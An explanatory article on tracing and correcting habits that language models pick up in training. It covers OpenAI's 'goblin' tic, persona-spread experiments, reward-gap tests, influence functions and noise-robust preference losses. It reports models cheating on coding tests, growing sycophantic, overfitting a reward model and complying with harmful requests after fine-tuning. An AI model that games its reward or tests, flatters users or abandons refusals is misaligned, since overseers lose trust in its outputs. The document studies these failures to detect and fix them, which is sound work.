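OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

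With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI investigated again. ChatGPT users could then choose between several personalities, including one called Nerdy, which was instructed in its system prompt to use playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI found a cause in the training data that was more direct than differences between users, though people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

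The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. That percentage doesn't measure the size of the bonus, but even a small bonus can make a rare word much more common. By the formula above, a scaled bonus of 1 in each of three rounds of training would make the word about 20 times as common.

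This explained the goblins in answers written under the Nerdy prompt, the only answers the reward applied to. It didn't explain the other third of the mentions, which appeared in answers to users who had not chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked creature words during training, with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 10% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The training seems to have made the model more likely to mention goblins in general, not just under the Nerdy prompt.

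The habit could also return through fine-tuning data. Once the policy mentioned goblins more often, some of its answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned to imitate them. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the reward, so switching off the Nerdy reward would not remove goblins already in the examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

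OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never included the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that the instruction also forbids mentioning gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The instruction reduces these mentions without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it and bring the mentions back.

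The account doesn't give the absolute frequency of goblins. It also doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward or without the reused answers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the habit in GPT-5.5. OpenAI says its evidence suggests that the habit transferred from Nerdy, which seems a fair description.

Goblins are fairly harmless and easy to count, but other habits may be harder to trace. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on overused words such as "delve" and concludes that preference training is a plausible but unproven cause. It found few comparable measurements for the newest models. It also describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points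 higher than before, while their standard benchmark scores stayed intact. Training for a personality can therefore have side effects much worse than frequent mentions of goblins, and a developer who checks only the usual benchmarks could miss them.

### Why does a habit spread beyond its prompt?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the goblin case in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users' solutions, or cheating on coding tests. For each behaviour, they trained a separate copy of both models with each of 15 system prompts, making 120 models in all. They then tested every model under its own training prompt and under others.

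How far a habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", goblins also appeared under many other prompts. With some more distinctive training prompts, they appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and more local personas that particular prompts bring out. The effects of training that changes the default persona should therefore spread widely. To test this, they measured, before any fine-tuning, how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. The further the prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

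They also intervened directly. They trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did with no special prompt, using unrelated web text, and only then taught it one of the behaviours under the playful prompt. They measured narrowness as the behaviour's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts, in percentage points:

| Behaviour | Narrowness without the extra step | Narrowness after moving "playful" towards the default |
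| --- | --- | --- |
| Goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

Sycophancy and cheating became almost as common under other prompts as under the one used in training. Goblins remained fairly confined to the training prompt, so closeness to the default persona is not the whole explanation, and it fits goblins, the case that prompted the study, least well. The models were small, and these comparisons used supervised fine-tuning on examples that all showed the behaviour, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with a reward. Only OpenAI could measure whether the Nerdy prompt was close to ChatGPT's default persona.

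Another of the study's experiments is relevant to the Codex patch. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen without a system prompt until it accepted every harmful request in a test. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. An instruction can therefore suppress much of a trained habit but still leave a substantial part of it.

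The team's own remedy is a penalty, added during training, that keeps the model's behaviour under a reference prompt close to what it was before. In a reinforcement learning experiment, ordinary training led to cheating in 42% to 55% of cases. With the penalty, the model cheated in at most 0.2% of cases under every prompt tested and kept its gains in accuracy. A developer would have to add the penalty before knowing which habit the model would learn from the reward, but wouldn't need a list of forbidden words.

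## How can one tell whether a correction got through?

A developer can test a correction in five steps:

1. Count the fault's downvotes at each stage of the pipeline.
2. Hold out some of the downvoted answers, each with a corrected version.
3. Measure the reward gap on these pairs with the current reward model.
4. Retrain the reward model on the other corrections and measure the gap again.
5. Train the new policy and measure how often it produces the fault, on the original prompts and on unlike ones.

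The first step that gives a bad result shows where to look. If the corrections disappear before training, a better training method won't help. If the reward gap has changed but the policy hasn't, more downvotes probably won't help.

### Count the downvotes at every stage

To count a fault, a team needs a definition narrow enough to apply to any record, such as "names the wrong capital city" rather than "is unreliable". Each vote also needs an identifier that stays with it through filtering and pairing. The numbers below are invented.

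| Stage | Downvotes for wrong capitals | All downvotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logged | 400 | 40,000 |
| Left after privacy filtering | 380 | 38,000 |
| Left after removing similar prompts | 40 | 19,000 |
| Paired with a better answer | 30 | 14,000 |
| In the current reward model's training data | 30 | 14,000 |

The second column shows whether a step removes downvotes about this fault more often than downvotes about others. Dropping similar prompts removed half of all downvotes but almost 90% of those about capitals, because people ask about capitals in much the same words. In Meta's pipeline for AI characters, Nie and colleagues also group user prompts by similarity and drop those that are close to others, to avoid redundancy. Such a filter may discard reports of a fault as redundant when many people use similar words.

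### Measure the reward gap before and after

The held-out pairs should differ from the training pairs in more than wording. If a question about Australia's capital appears in both sets, the test mostly measures memory. The corrected answer should also stay as close as possible to the original, ideally changing only "Sydney" to "Canberra", so that differences in style don't affect the gap.

Pairwise accuracy alone is a poor measure because, as with random flips, the score gap can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. Two reward models may spread their scores differently, so their average gaps may not be directly comparable. Dividing each model's average gap by the standard deviation of its scores on ordinary answers corrects for this. Shapira and colleagues compare the tails of the score distributions as well as the averages, which helps because a few very high scores can dominate policy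 training.

Retraining changes some rankings even without new corrections. If a team tests only on the held-out pairs that the old reward model ranked wrongly, accuracy starts at 0% and can only rise, and some near-ties will flip by chance. It would be fairer to test on all the held-out pairs and to train a second new reward model on the same data without the corrections. The difference in accuracy between the two new models is the effect of the corrections.

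### How many pairs does the test need?

Suppose the team wants to distinguish a reward model that ranks 60% of the held-out pairs correctly from one that guesses. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). The standard formula gives

n = ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 194 pairs, the reward model has to rank about 111 correctly to pass.

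| True accuracy | Pairs needed to tell it from 50% |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 194 |
| 70% | about 47 |

These have to be independent pairs. Ten complaints about one answer, or a hundred variants of one question, count for much less.

To compare the old and new reward models, the team should score the same pairs with both and count the rankings that changed in each direction. If 40 of the 194 pairs go from wrong to right and 20 go from right to wrong, accuracy rises by about 10 percentage points. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

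### Why can a general test set miss the failure?

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) includes a test set of 16,038 pairs labelled by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Suppose 80 of these pairs (0.5%) involve a certain fault, and a reward model that ranks 65% of all pairs correctly starts getting all 80 wrong. Its overall accuracy falls from 65.0% to 64.7%. Nobody would notice this drop because it is within the margin of error, which is about 0.7 points either way.

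The labels in a general test set may also share the bias that a team is looking for. On the harder prompts in one such set, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer answer, agreed with people 59.8% of the time, more often than five trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. On questions with checkable answers, the baseline averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing.

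Frick and colleagues also tested which scores predict the quality of the trained policy. They used nine reward models to pick training data for copies of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted those votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Nine reward models is a small sample, but the result makes sense if policies exploit whatever a reward model scores badly. However, categories such as mathematics and coding are far too broad to reveal a fault that affects only capital cities.

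### Does the new policy still produce the fault?

Measuring a rare fault requires many answers. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% with the same error rates as above, a team needs about 2,300 answers from each policy, preferably to many different prompts. If 300 answers contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

Testing the policy on the original prompts shows whether it learned the correction at all, and testing it on different kinds of prompts, such as questions about currencies or the dates of treaties, shows whether it learned anything more general. The team should also include prompts where the criticised behaviour is appropriate, such as requests for a structured report if the complaint was about headings.

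The wording of the prompts can change the measured rate considerably. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose 1,000 factual questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for an immediate correction, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Models generally switched more often when the challenge was more forceful. They also switched more often when the user named a particular wrong answer. A team that changes its challenges between two versions of a policy could mistake the effect of the new wording for an improvement in the policy.

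*SWAY* (2026) uses matched prompts to isolate sycophancy. Both prompts in a pair have the same factual content, but the user leans towards a claim in one and away from it in the other. If the model's position shifts, the user's stance must have caused it.

### Meta's twelfth version

A high score from the reward model can't replace these counts. Before releasing a new chat model for its AI characters, Meta measures a win rate, or how often a reward model scores the new model's answer higher than the old one's. It uses two reward models, one for user traffic and one for internal traffic from staff and annotators.

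For the twelfth version, the reward model for user traffic gave a win rate of 70.7%, while the one for internal traffic gave 43.7%. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement depth (the average amount of engagement among people who used the product) fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth (how regularly people engage) was almost unchanged at +0.05%.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the reward model for user traffic by moving towards answers that this model couldn't judge reliably. Counting the answers with emojis would also have raised suspicion, because their share had spiked in versions 11 and 12.

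Meta then decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. But the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emojis, so the limits may not fully explain the rise.

The numbers are unlikely to apply elsewhere. They come from one company's observations of a few versions, only one of which failed so clearly, and the paper elsewhere gives the ceiling as 70%. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so a team replacing a poor model with a much better one would likely see well over 65%. Disagreement between two reward models trained on different data is probably a more useful warning for other teams.

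### Matched comparison

When a correction doesn't get through, some other feature of the answers may be outweighing it. A team can check for this with a matched comparison, scoring answers to the same task with and without the suspect feature, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins. The main difficulty is keeping the two sets of answers equal in quality.

One way is to vary the feature and the quality separately. These invented scores fit the earlier example of a reward model with a bonus for headings:

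| | Plain | With headings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names Canberra | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Names Sydney | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Headings add 0.8 to the score whether or not the answer is right, and naming the right city adds 0.5 with or without headings. Comparing only the plain Canberra answer with the Sydney answer that has headings would have shown that the ranking was wrong, but not why.

A program can delete headings without touching the text, but changing an answer's confidence or tone requires a rewrite, usually by a language model, which may also fix the grammar or add detail. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. Suppose a confident answer scores 2.0 and a rewrite without the confidence scores 1.9, which suggests that confidence adds only 0.1. A second rewrite puts the confidence back and scores 2.5. Both rewrites include the language model's other improvements,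 so the better estimate is 2.5 − 1.9 = 0.6. The first estimate was too low because those improvements had raised the score of the less confident version. The method works only if the second rewrite makes few further improvements of its own.

Length is harder to isolate because longer answers often contain more information. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real differences in content. To test length fairly, a researcher could pad an answer without adding facts, then ask people who don't know the test's purpose whether the two versions are equally informative.

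Counting features is an easier way to find ones worth testing. Nie and colleagues compare how often features such as emojis or stock phrases appear in chosen and rejected answers. They also count these features in the model's answers after each stage of training, which can show when a habit appeared. The counts don't control for answer quality, so a feature that is more common in chosen answers is only a candidate for a matched comparison.

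### Which labels moved the score?

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model once for every example, which is far too expensive. The estimate uses gradients instead:

influence of a pair = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_pair

Here ∇ℓ_pair is the gradient of the training loss on that pair, which shows how the pair pushes the reward model's parameters to change. H is the curvature of the total training loss, which shows how strongly the rest of the data resists that change. ∇L_test shows how a change in the parameters would affect the loss on a chosen set of test pairs. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would increase the reward model's loss on those test pairs.

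The earlier example with 50 corrections and 450 older labels has only one parameter, the reward gap, which training sets at −2.2. At that value, each correction contributes an upward gradient of 0.9, each older label contributes a downward gradient of 0.1, and the curvature of the total loss is 500 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 45. One more correction would therefore raise the gap by 0.9/45 = 0.020, and one more older label would lower it by 0.1/45 = 0.002. Refitting the model with 51 corrections also raises the gap by ln(51/450) − ln(50/450) = 0.020.

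Each correction thus has nine times the influence of an older label, but older labels outnumber corrections nine to one. A search for the label blocking the corrections would find 450 labels that each contribute the same small amount. Influence functions are more useful when a few wrong labels cause most of the damage.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested the method on reward models built from Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. To find the reversed labels, they used test pairs in which the chosen answer was concise, or helpful without flattery.

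Here, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a reversed label looks more suspicious than an untouched one. It was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods and 0.5 for guessing.

The researchers then searched the original labels for a bias towards length and had people re-rate the 100 most suspicious pairs, along with 100 random ones:

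| Pairs | Original label wrong | Original label right | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found wrong labels at more than three times the rate of random selection. But reversing all 100 suspicious labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, so the method is better for choosing which pairs to re-rate.

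For 100,000 pairs, the method took 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients, then 92 seconds to compute the influences. DataInf, an earlier method, took 28.8 hours. As few as 50 test pairs were enough if they resembled the training data, but with test pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620.

The held-out corrections from the second step of the test procedure would make good test pairs. But once a team has used them to decide which labels to change, it needs fresh pairs to check whether the change worked.

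The choice of test pairs also determines which labels count as harmful. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence methods often disagree because they measure different things, not only because their estimates are inaccurate. A label's estimated influence depends on the behaviour a team wants to explain, the change it imagines making to each example (such as removing the label or reversing it), and how it assumes the model would then train.

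### Checking the answer by retraining

The best check on any such method is to change the suspicious data and train again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained with DPO on 378,000 preference pairs. During that training, the model had begun to comply with certain harmful requests it used to refuse, if they came with a formatting instruction.

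For their main method, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal state differed between its old refusals and its new answers, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in a similar way. This method didn't use influence functions. Removing the 30,000 most similar pairs and retraining reduced the fault by 63%. Reversing those pairs' labels instead reduced it by 78%, but slightly lowered the model's score on a mathematics test.

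The search cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. Both alternatives reduced the fault less at that scale, though they did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

Blank and colleagues tried the same method on OLMo 3 7B, whose rate of giving in to users' challenges had risen from 12% to 32% during DPO. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce that rate.

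The individual labels looked sound. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, a large and rather sycophantic model wrote every chosen answer, and a small model that was rarely sycophantic wrote every rejected one. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing all its labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The difference between the two models was spread across the whole dataset, so there was no small set of bad pairs to find.

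Teams should compare groups of data as well as individual labels. In Goodfire's experiment, removing all the data from the worst four of the 20 models that wrote answers reduced the fault by 84%, more than removing the most suspicious pairs did.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that on supervised fine-tuning data, none of the standard filtering methods beat random removal for most behaviours. One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", but removing the most suspicious 10% of documents didn't make the model say this less often.

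Reinforcement learning adds difficulties because the policy trains on its own answers. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, taught a small model to respond to a nonsense word with another nonsense word, so the cause was known. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without looking at the behaviour, was 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance at finding the steps responsible. It matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. Results for identifying individual answers varied between runs. In a closely related set-up, retraining without the responsible answers weakened the behaviour, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

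### Checks on the raters

If the pipeline works and the reward model has learned its labels, the labels themselves may be wrong. Three common checks catch different errors:

| Check | What it can catch | Systematic errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show a rater the same pair twice | Slips, guessing and, if the answers swap places, a preference for the first one | Any bias the rater applies consistently, such as a taste for headings |
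| Include pairs with known answers | Carelessness and ignorance of the facts tested | Errors in the answer key, and biases that happen to favour the right answers |
| Have other people re-rate the pair | One rater's quirks or misreading of the guidelines | Biases that the raters share |

Repeated pairs also give a rough estimate of the flip rate. If a rater has a firm preference but picks the wrong response with probability e each time, the two labels agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². A flip rate of 10% gives 82% agreement, and 20% gives 68%. The estimate will be too low if raters remember their first choice, and too high if they have no clear preference on many pairs.

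Some of the pairs with known answers should contrast a plain, correct response with a wrong one that looks impressive, so that a rater can't do well by always picking the response with headings. Pairs with known answers still can't directly test judgements of taste or kindness.

Re-rating is most informative when the second group has more time, access to sources or expert knowledge than the first.

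Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes over time, since agreement between raters can't reveal a shift that affects all of them. A team would check whether choices drift during a work session or over several months, and whether many raters shift together after a change in schedule or material. It would have to allow for changes in topics, guidelines and the models being rated, any of which could produce the same pattern. The check would also miss a bias that raters have had from the first day, because it causes no drift.

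## Which repairs work against which kind of error?

A repair that suits one kind of error can make another worse. A method that ignores labels the model finds implausible will drop many misclicks, but it will also drop the 50 corrections that contradict 450 older labels. Each repair also depends on something the team has to know or have in advance:

| Problem | Repair | What the team needs first |
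| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | Correct the loss for the flip rate | The flip rate |
| Scattered, badly wrong labels | Limit or drop labels the model finds implausible | A rough idea of how many are wrong, and errors that follow no pattern |
| Labels that hide the strength of a preference | Train on graded labels | Raters who gave grades |
| Extreme scores on unfamiliar answers | Regularise the scores | Nothing about the labels |
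| Systematic errors | New pairs, balanced data or better-informed raters | The nature of the error, or people who don't make it |
| Lost feedback | Pair the bad answer with a corrected one, retrain sooner, or penalise the fault separately | The right answer, or a reliable way to detect the fault |

### Correcting the loss for the flip rate

Random flips have a predictable average effect, so a team that knows the flip rate can subtract it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss for each pair:

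corrected loss = ((1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) − e · L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2e)

Here e is the flip rate, L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the pair's label reversed.

To see why this works, let L_true be the loss with the true label and L_false the loss with the wrong one. A share 1 − e of the labels are true, and each contributes (1 − e) · L_true − e · L_false before the division. The remaining share e are flipped, and each contributes (1 − e) · L_false − e · L_true. Averaging over all the labels cancels the L_false terms and leaves ((1 − e)² − e²) · L_true, which equals (1 − 2e) · L_true. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss on clean labels.

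Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the model scores the Canberra answer 1 point above the Sydney answer:

| Label in the data | Share | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True (Canberra) | 80% | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Flipped (Sydney) | 20% | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The corrected average of 0.31 is what the ordinary loss would be if every label were correct. The same formula works for both a separate reward model and DPO.

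The correction fixes the average but can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. By the paper's bound, the number of pairs needed still grows by roughly the same factor as without the correction, 1/(1 − 2e)². The correction also makes each label affect the scores more strongly. In the example, a flipped label pushes the scores the wrong way with a strength of 1.06 instead of 0.73, and the more numerous true labels have to outweigh it.

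Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier gave the resulting policy an average score of 0.99, the same as a policy trained on clean labels, while plain DPO reached 0.88. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had removed the most closely matched pairs from the data and knew the flip rate, having added the flips themselves.

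In real data, nobody knows the flip rate, and a wrong guess distorts the gaps. The next table covers a clear preference (p = 0.9) and a close call (p = 0.6), assuming a true flip rate of 20% and unlimited labels.

| Assumed flip rate | Gap, clear preference | Gap, close call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no correction) | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 20% (right) | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 3.89 | 0.49 |
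| 30% | grows without limit | 0.62 |

Guessing too low a flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, which is fairly harmless, but guessing too high is worse. Suppose the guess is 30%. If that were right, at most 70% of labels could favour one answer, but here 74% do. The corrected loss therefore keeps falling as the reward gap widens, and the gap grows until training ends or some other limit stops it. Even using the correct average flip rate can cause this on easy pairs, where raters probably make fewer mistakes than on hard ones.

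The paper suggests choosing e by cross-validation, which works best with a clean set of test labels. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) later compared the corrected loss with plain DPO on conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of the labels flipped. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the corrected loss won 57.4% of comparisons and plain DPO won 58.0%. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.9% and 60.2%. These differences are too small to say which is better, but the corrected loss no longer had the large advantage it showed on film reviews.

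Correcting for random flips does harm when the error is systematic. Raters who overrate the confident Sydney answer choose the Canberra answer 43% of the time, so Canberra scores 0.3 points below Sydney. If a team mistakes this disagreement for random flips at a rate of 20%, the corrected loss increases Sydney's lead to 0.5 points.

### Treating some labels as outliers

Other methods look for individual labels that contradict what the model has learned from the rest. An early one is R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*. It gives every label its own offset δ, so that the predicted probability of the label becomes

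σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)

A positive offset makes an odd label likely without changing any score. It also adds λδ to the loss, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team sets, so training uses an offset only when a label fits badly. The best offset has an exact formula:

δ = max(0, ln(1/λ − 1) − (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

This caps each label's pull on the scores at λ. Suppose λ is 0.6 and a label contradicts the model by 3 points. The label would normally pull with a force of 0.95, but an offset of 2.6 reduces that to 0.6.

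Bukharin and colleagues added the offsets to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the resulting model had a win rate of 64.1% against the starting model, compared with 59.9% for plain DPO. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. Claude 3 judged the answers to 800 prompts per task, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Claude also agreed less often with the labels that had received an offset, which suggests that the method finds doubtful labels. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so it doesn't cover a constant flip rate.

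The cap also weakens good labels that are in the minority. In the example with 50 corrections and 450 older labels, the answer with headings ends up scoring 2.2 points higher under the ordinary loss. Setting λ to 0.6 reduces the pull of each correction from 0.9 to 0.6, and the gap grows to 2.6 points, even though the corrections favor the other answer.

Fujisawa and colleagues go further with a method called Hölder-DPO, which reduces the influence of an extreme outlier almost to zero. In their analysis, a label's influence is multiplied by a power of the probability the model gives it. The default power is 2, so a label with a probability of 5% keeps only 1/400 of its influence. In the multilingual test with 40% of labels flipped, Hölder-DPO won 63.1% and 64.7% of comparisons, about 5 points more than plain DPO. On real dialogue data, plain DPO did better still once the researchers removed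 the labels that Hölder-DPO flagged, so the method may be most useful for cleaning data.

Hölder-DPO assumes that a well-trained model would give every flipped label a very low probability. This fails when raters split 60 to 40, because the flipped label then has a probability of 40%. The method also estimates the share of wrong labels, but the estimate depends on the chosen power. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at the default setting and 41% with a power of 6.

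### Matching ratings with predictions

The most recent of these methods compares ratings of similar answers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues start from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches human ratings with the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching rating i with prediction j is

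distance between texts i and j + loss between rating i and prediction j

A match is good if the two texts mean similar things and the rating is close to the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every rating, so it would make the model fit the wrong ones too. SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share κ of the ratings and leaves out those with the worst matches. If a rater marks an answer as excellent while the model predicts low ratings for all similar answers, that rating probably stays unmatched. The reward model then trains on the matched ratings, and the process repeats with its new predictions.

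The best κ is roughly 1 minus the share of wrong labels, so a team still needs to estimate that share.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and measured how far the trained model's predictions were from the clean labels. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Standard training | Best earlier method | SelectiveRM without text distances | SelectiveRM |
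| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly beats standard training, but only narrowly beats the best earlier method. It does almost as well when it ignores how similar the texts are, so most of its gain comes from leaving ratings out. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B against the resulting reward model, its scores on three safety tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684.

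The reward model in the main experiments was a small network on top of an existing reward model's frozen internal state. The existing model had already learned a good deal about what people prefer, which may have made the flipped labels easier to spot. A team working on a new kind of judgement wouldn't have such a model to build on.

### Three estimates for one dataset

Several of these methods need the share of wrong labels, so it matters that the published estimates disagree. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an older tool for finding label errors, on five public datasets:

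| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

For HH-RLHF, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate about 25%, and Bukharin and colleagues found that only 1.2% of labels needed an offset.

The 39% is probably too high. Cleanlab received 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 pairs in the dataset's training set, so it seems to have judged each answer separately. But a rater's choice depends on both answers, and a good answer rejected for a better one would look mislabelled. The same problem could explain the figure for SHP, which is close to what would be expected if a single answer revealed almost nothing about whether it had been chosen.

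The 1.2% is hard to interpret because it depends on the choice of λ, which affects how far a label must contradict the model before R3M counts it as an outlier. None of the three figures is safe to use as a flip rate. Repeating pairs and having people re-rate a random sample would cost more but would measure the raters directly.

All three methods also treat agreement with the other labels as a sign that a label is right. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern in the clean data. If most raters overrate headings, the labels from the few who don't will look like errors. Yeh and colleagues' method, which cleans data using agreement among reward models, has the same weakness.

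### Graded labels

Binary labels leave out how strongly a rater prefers an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* keeps this information by training on seven grades, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Earlier methods also used grades, but engineers had to decide by hand how many points of reward "much better" was worth. This one learns thresholds that divide the range of reward gaps into seven sections. With t as the highest threshold, the probability of the top grade is

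P(much better) = σ(gap − t)

If t is 3, a gap of 4 points gives a 73% chance of the top grade, and a gap of 1 point gives 12%. A grade of "much better" therefore pushes the model toward a large gap, while "slightly better" pushes it toward a moderate one. A tie stays in the data as a grade of 0 and keeps the gap small.

When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, the graded version misranked 282 test pairs, 35% fewer than the standard version's 433. When the graded version was wrong, it preferred the worse answer by an average of 0.50 points, compared with 3.83 for the standard version, which the paper describes as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. But these averages aren't adjusted for the spread of each model's scores, and the graded method's penalty on large thresholds may have narrowed that model's spread.

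The graded version predicted the rater's grade to within one step on 72.5% of held-out pairs. The best older method reached 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores. The graded version's advantage in ranking answers was less consistent. With Zephyr-7B as the base model, it averaged 76.8% on RewardBench, while a simpler method that converts grades into fixed probabilities averaged 80.7%.

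Graded labels supply the missing information about how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, but they don't remove bias. If raters consistently call answers with headings "much better", the reward model will learn a larger bonus for headings than it would from binary labels.

### Steadier scores on unfamiliar answers

Even with perfect labels, a reward model may give extreme scores to answers unlike any in its training data, and the policy can exploit those scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the problem to a large spread in the size of the network's internal states. They add a penalty that pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, which discourages unusually large ones. Scores of +1 and −1 sum to zero just as 0 and 0 do, so the penalty doesn't have to shrink the gap between two answers'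 scores.

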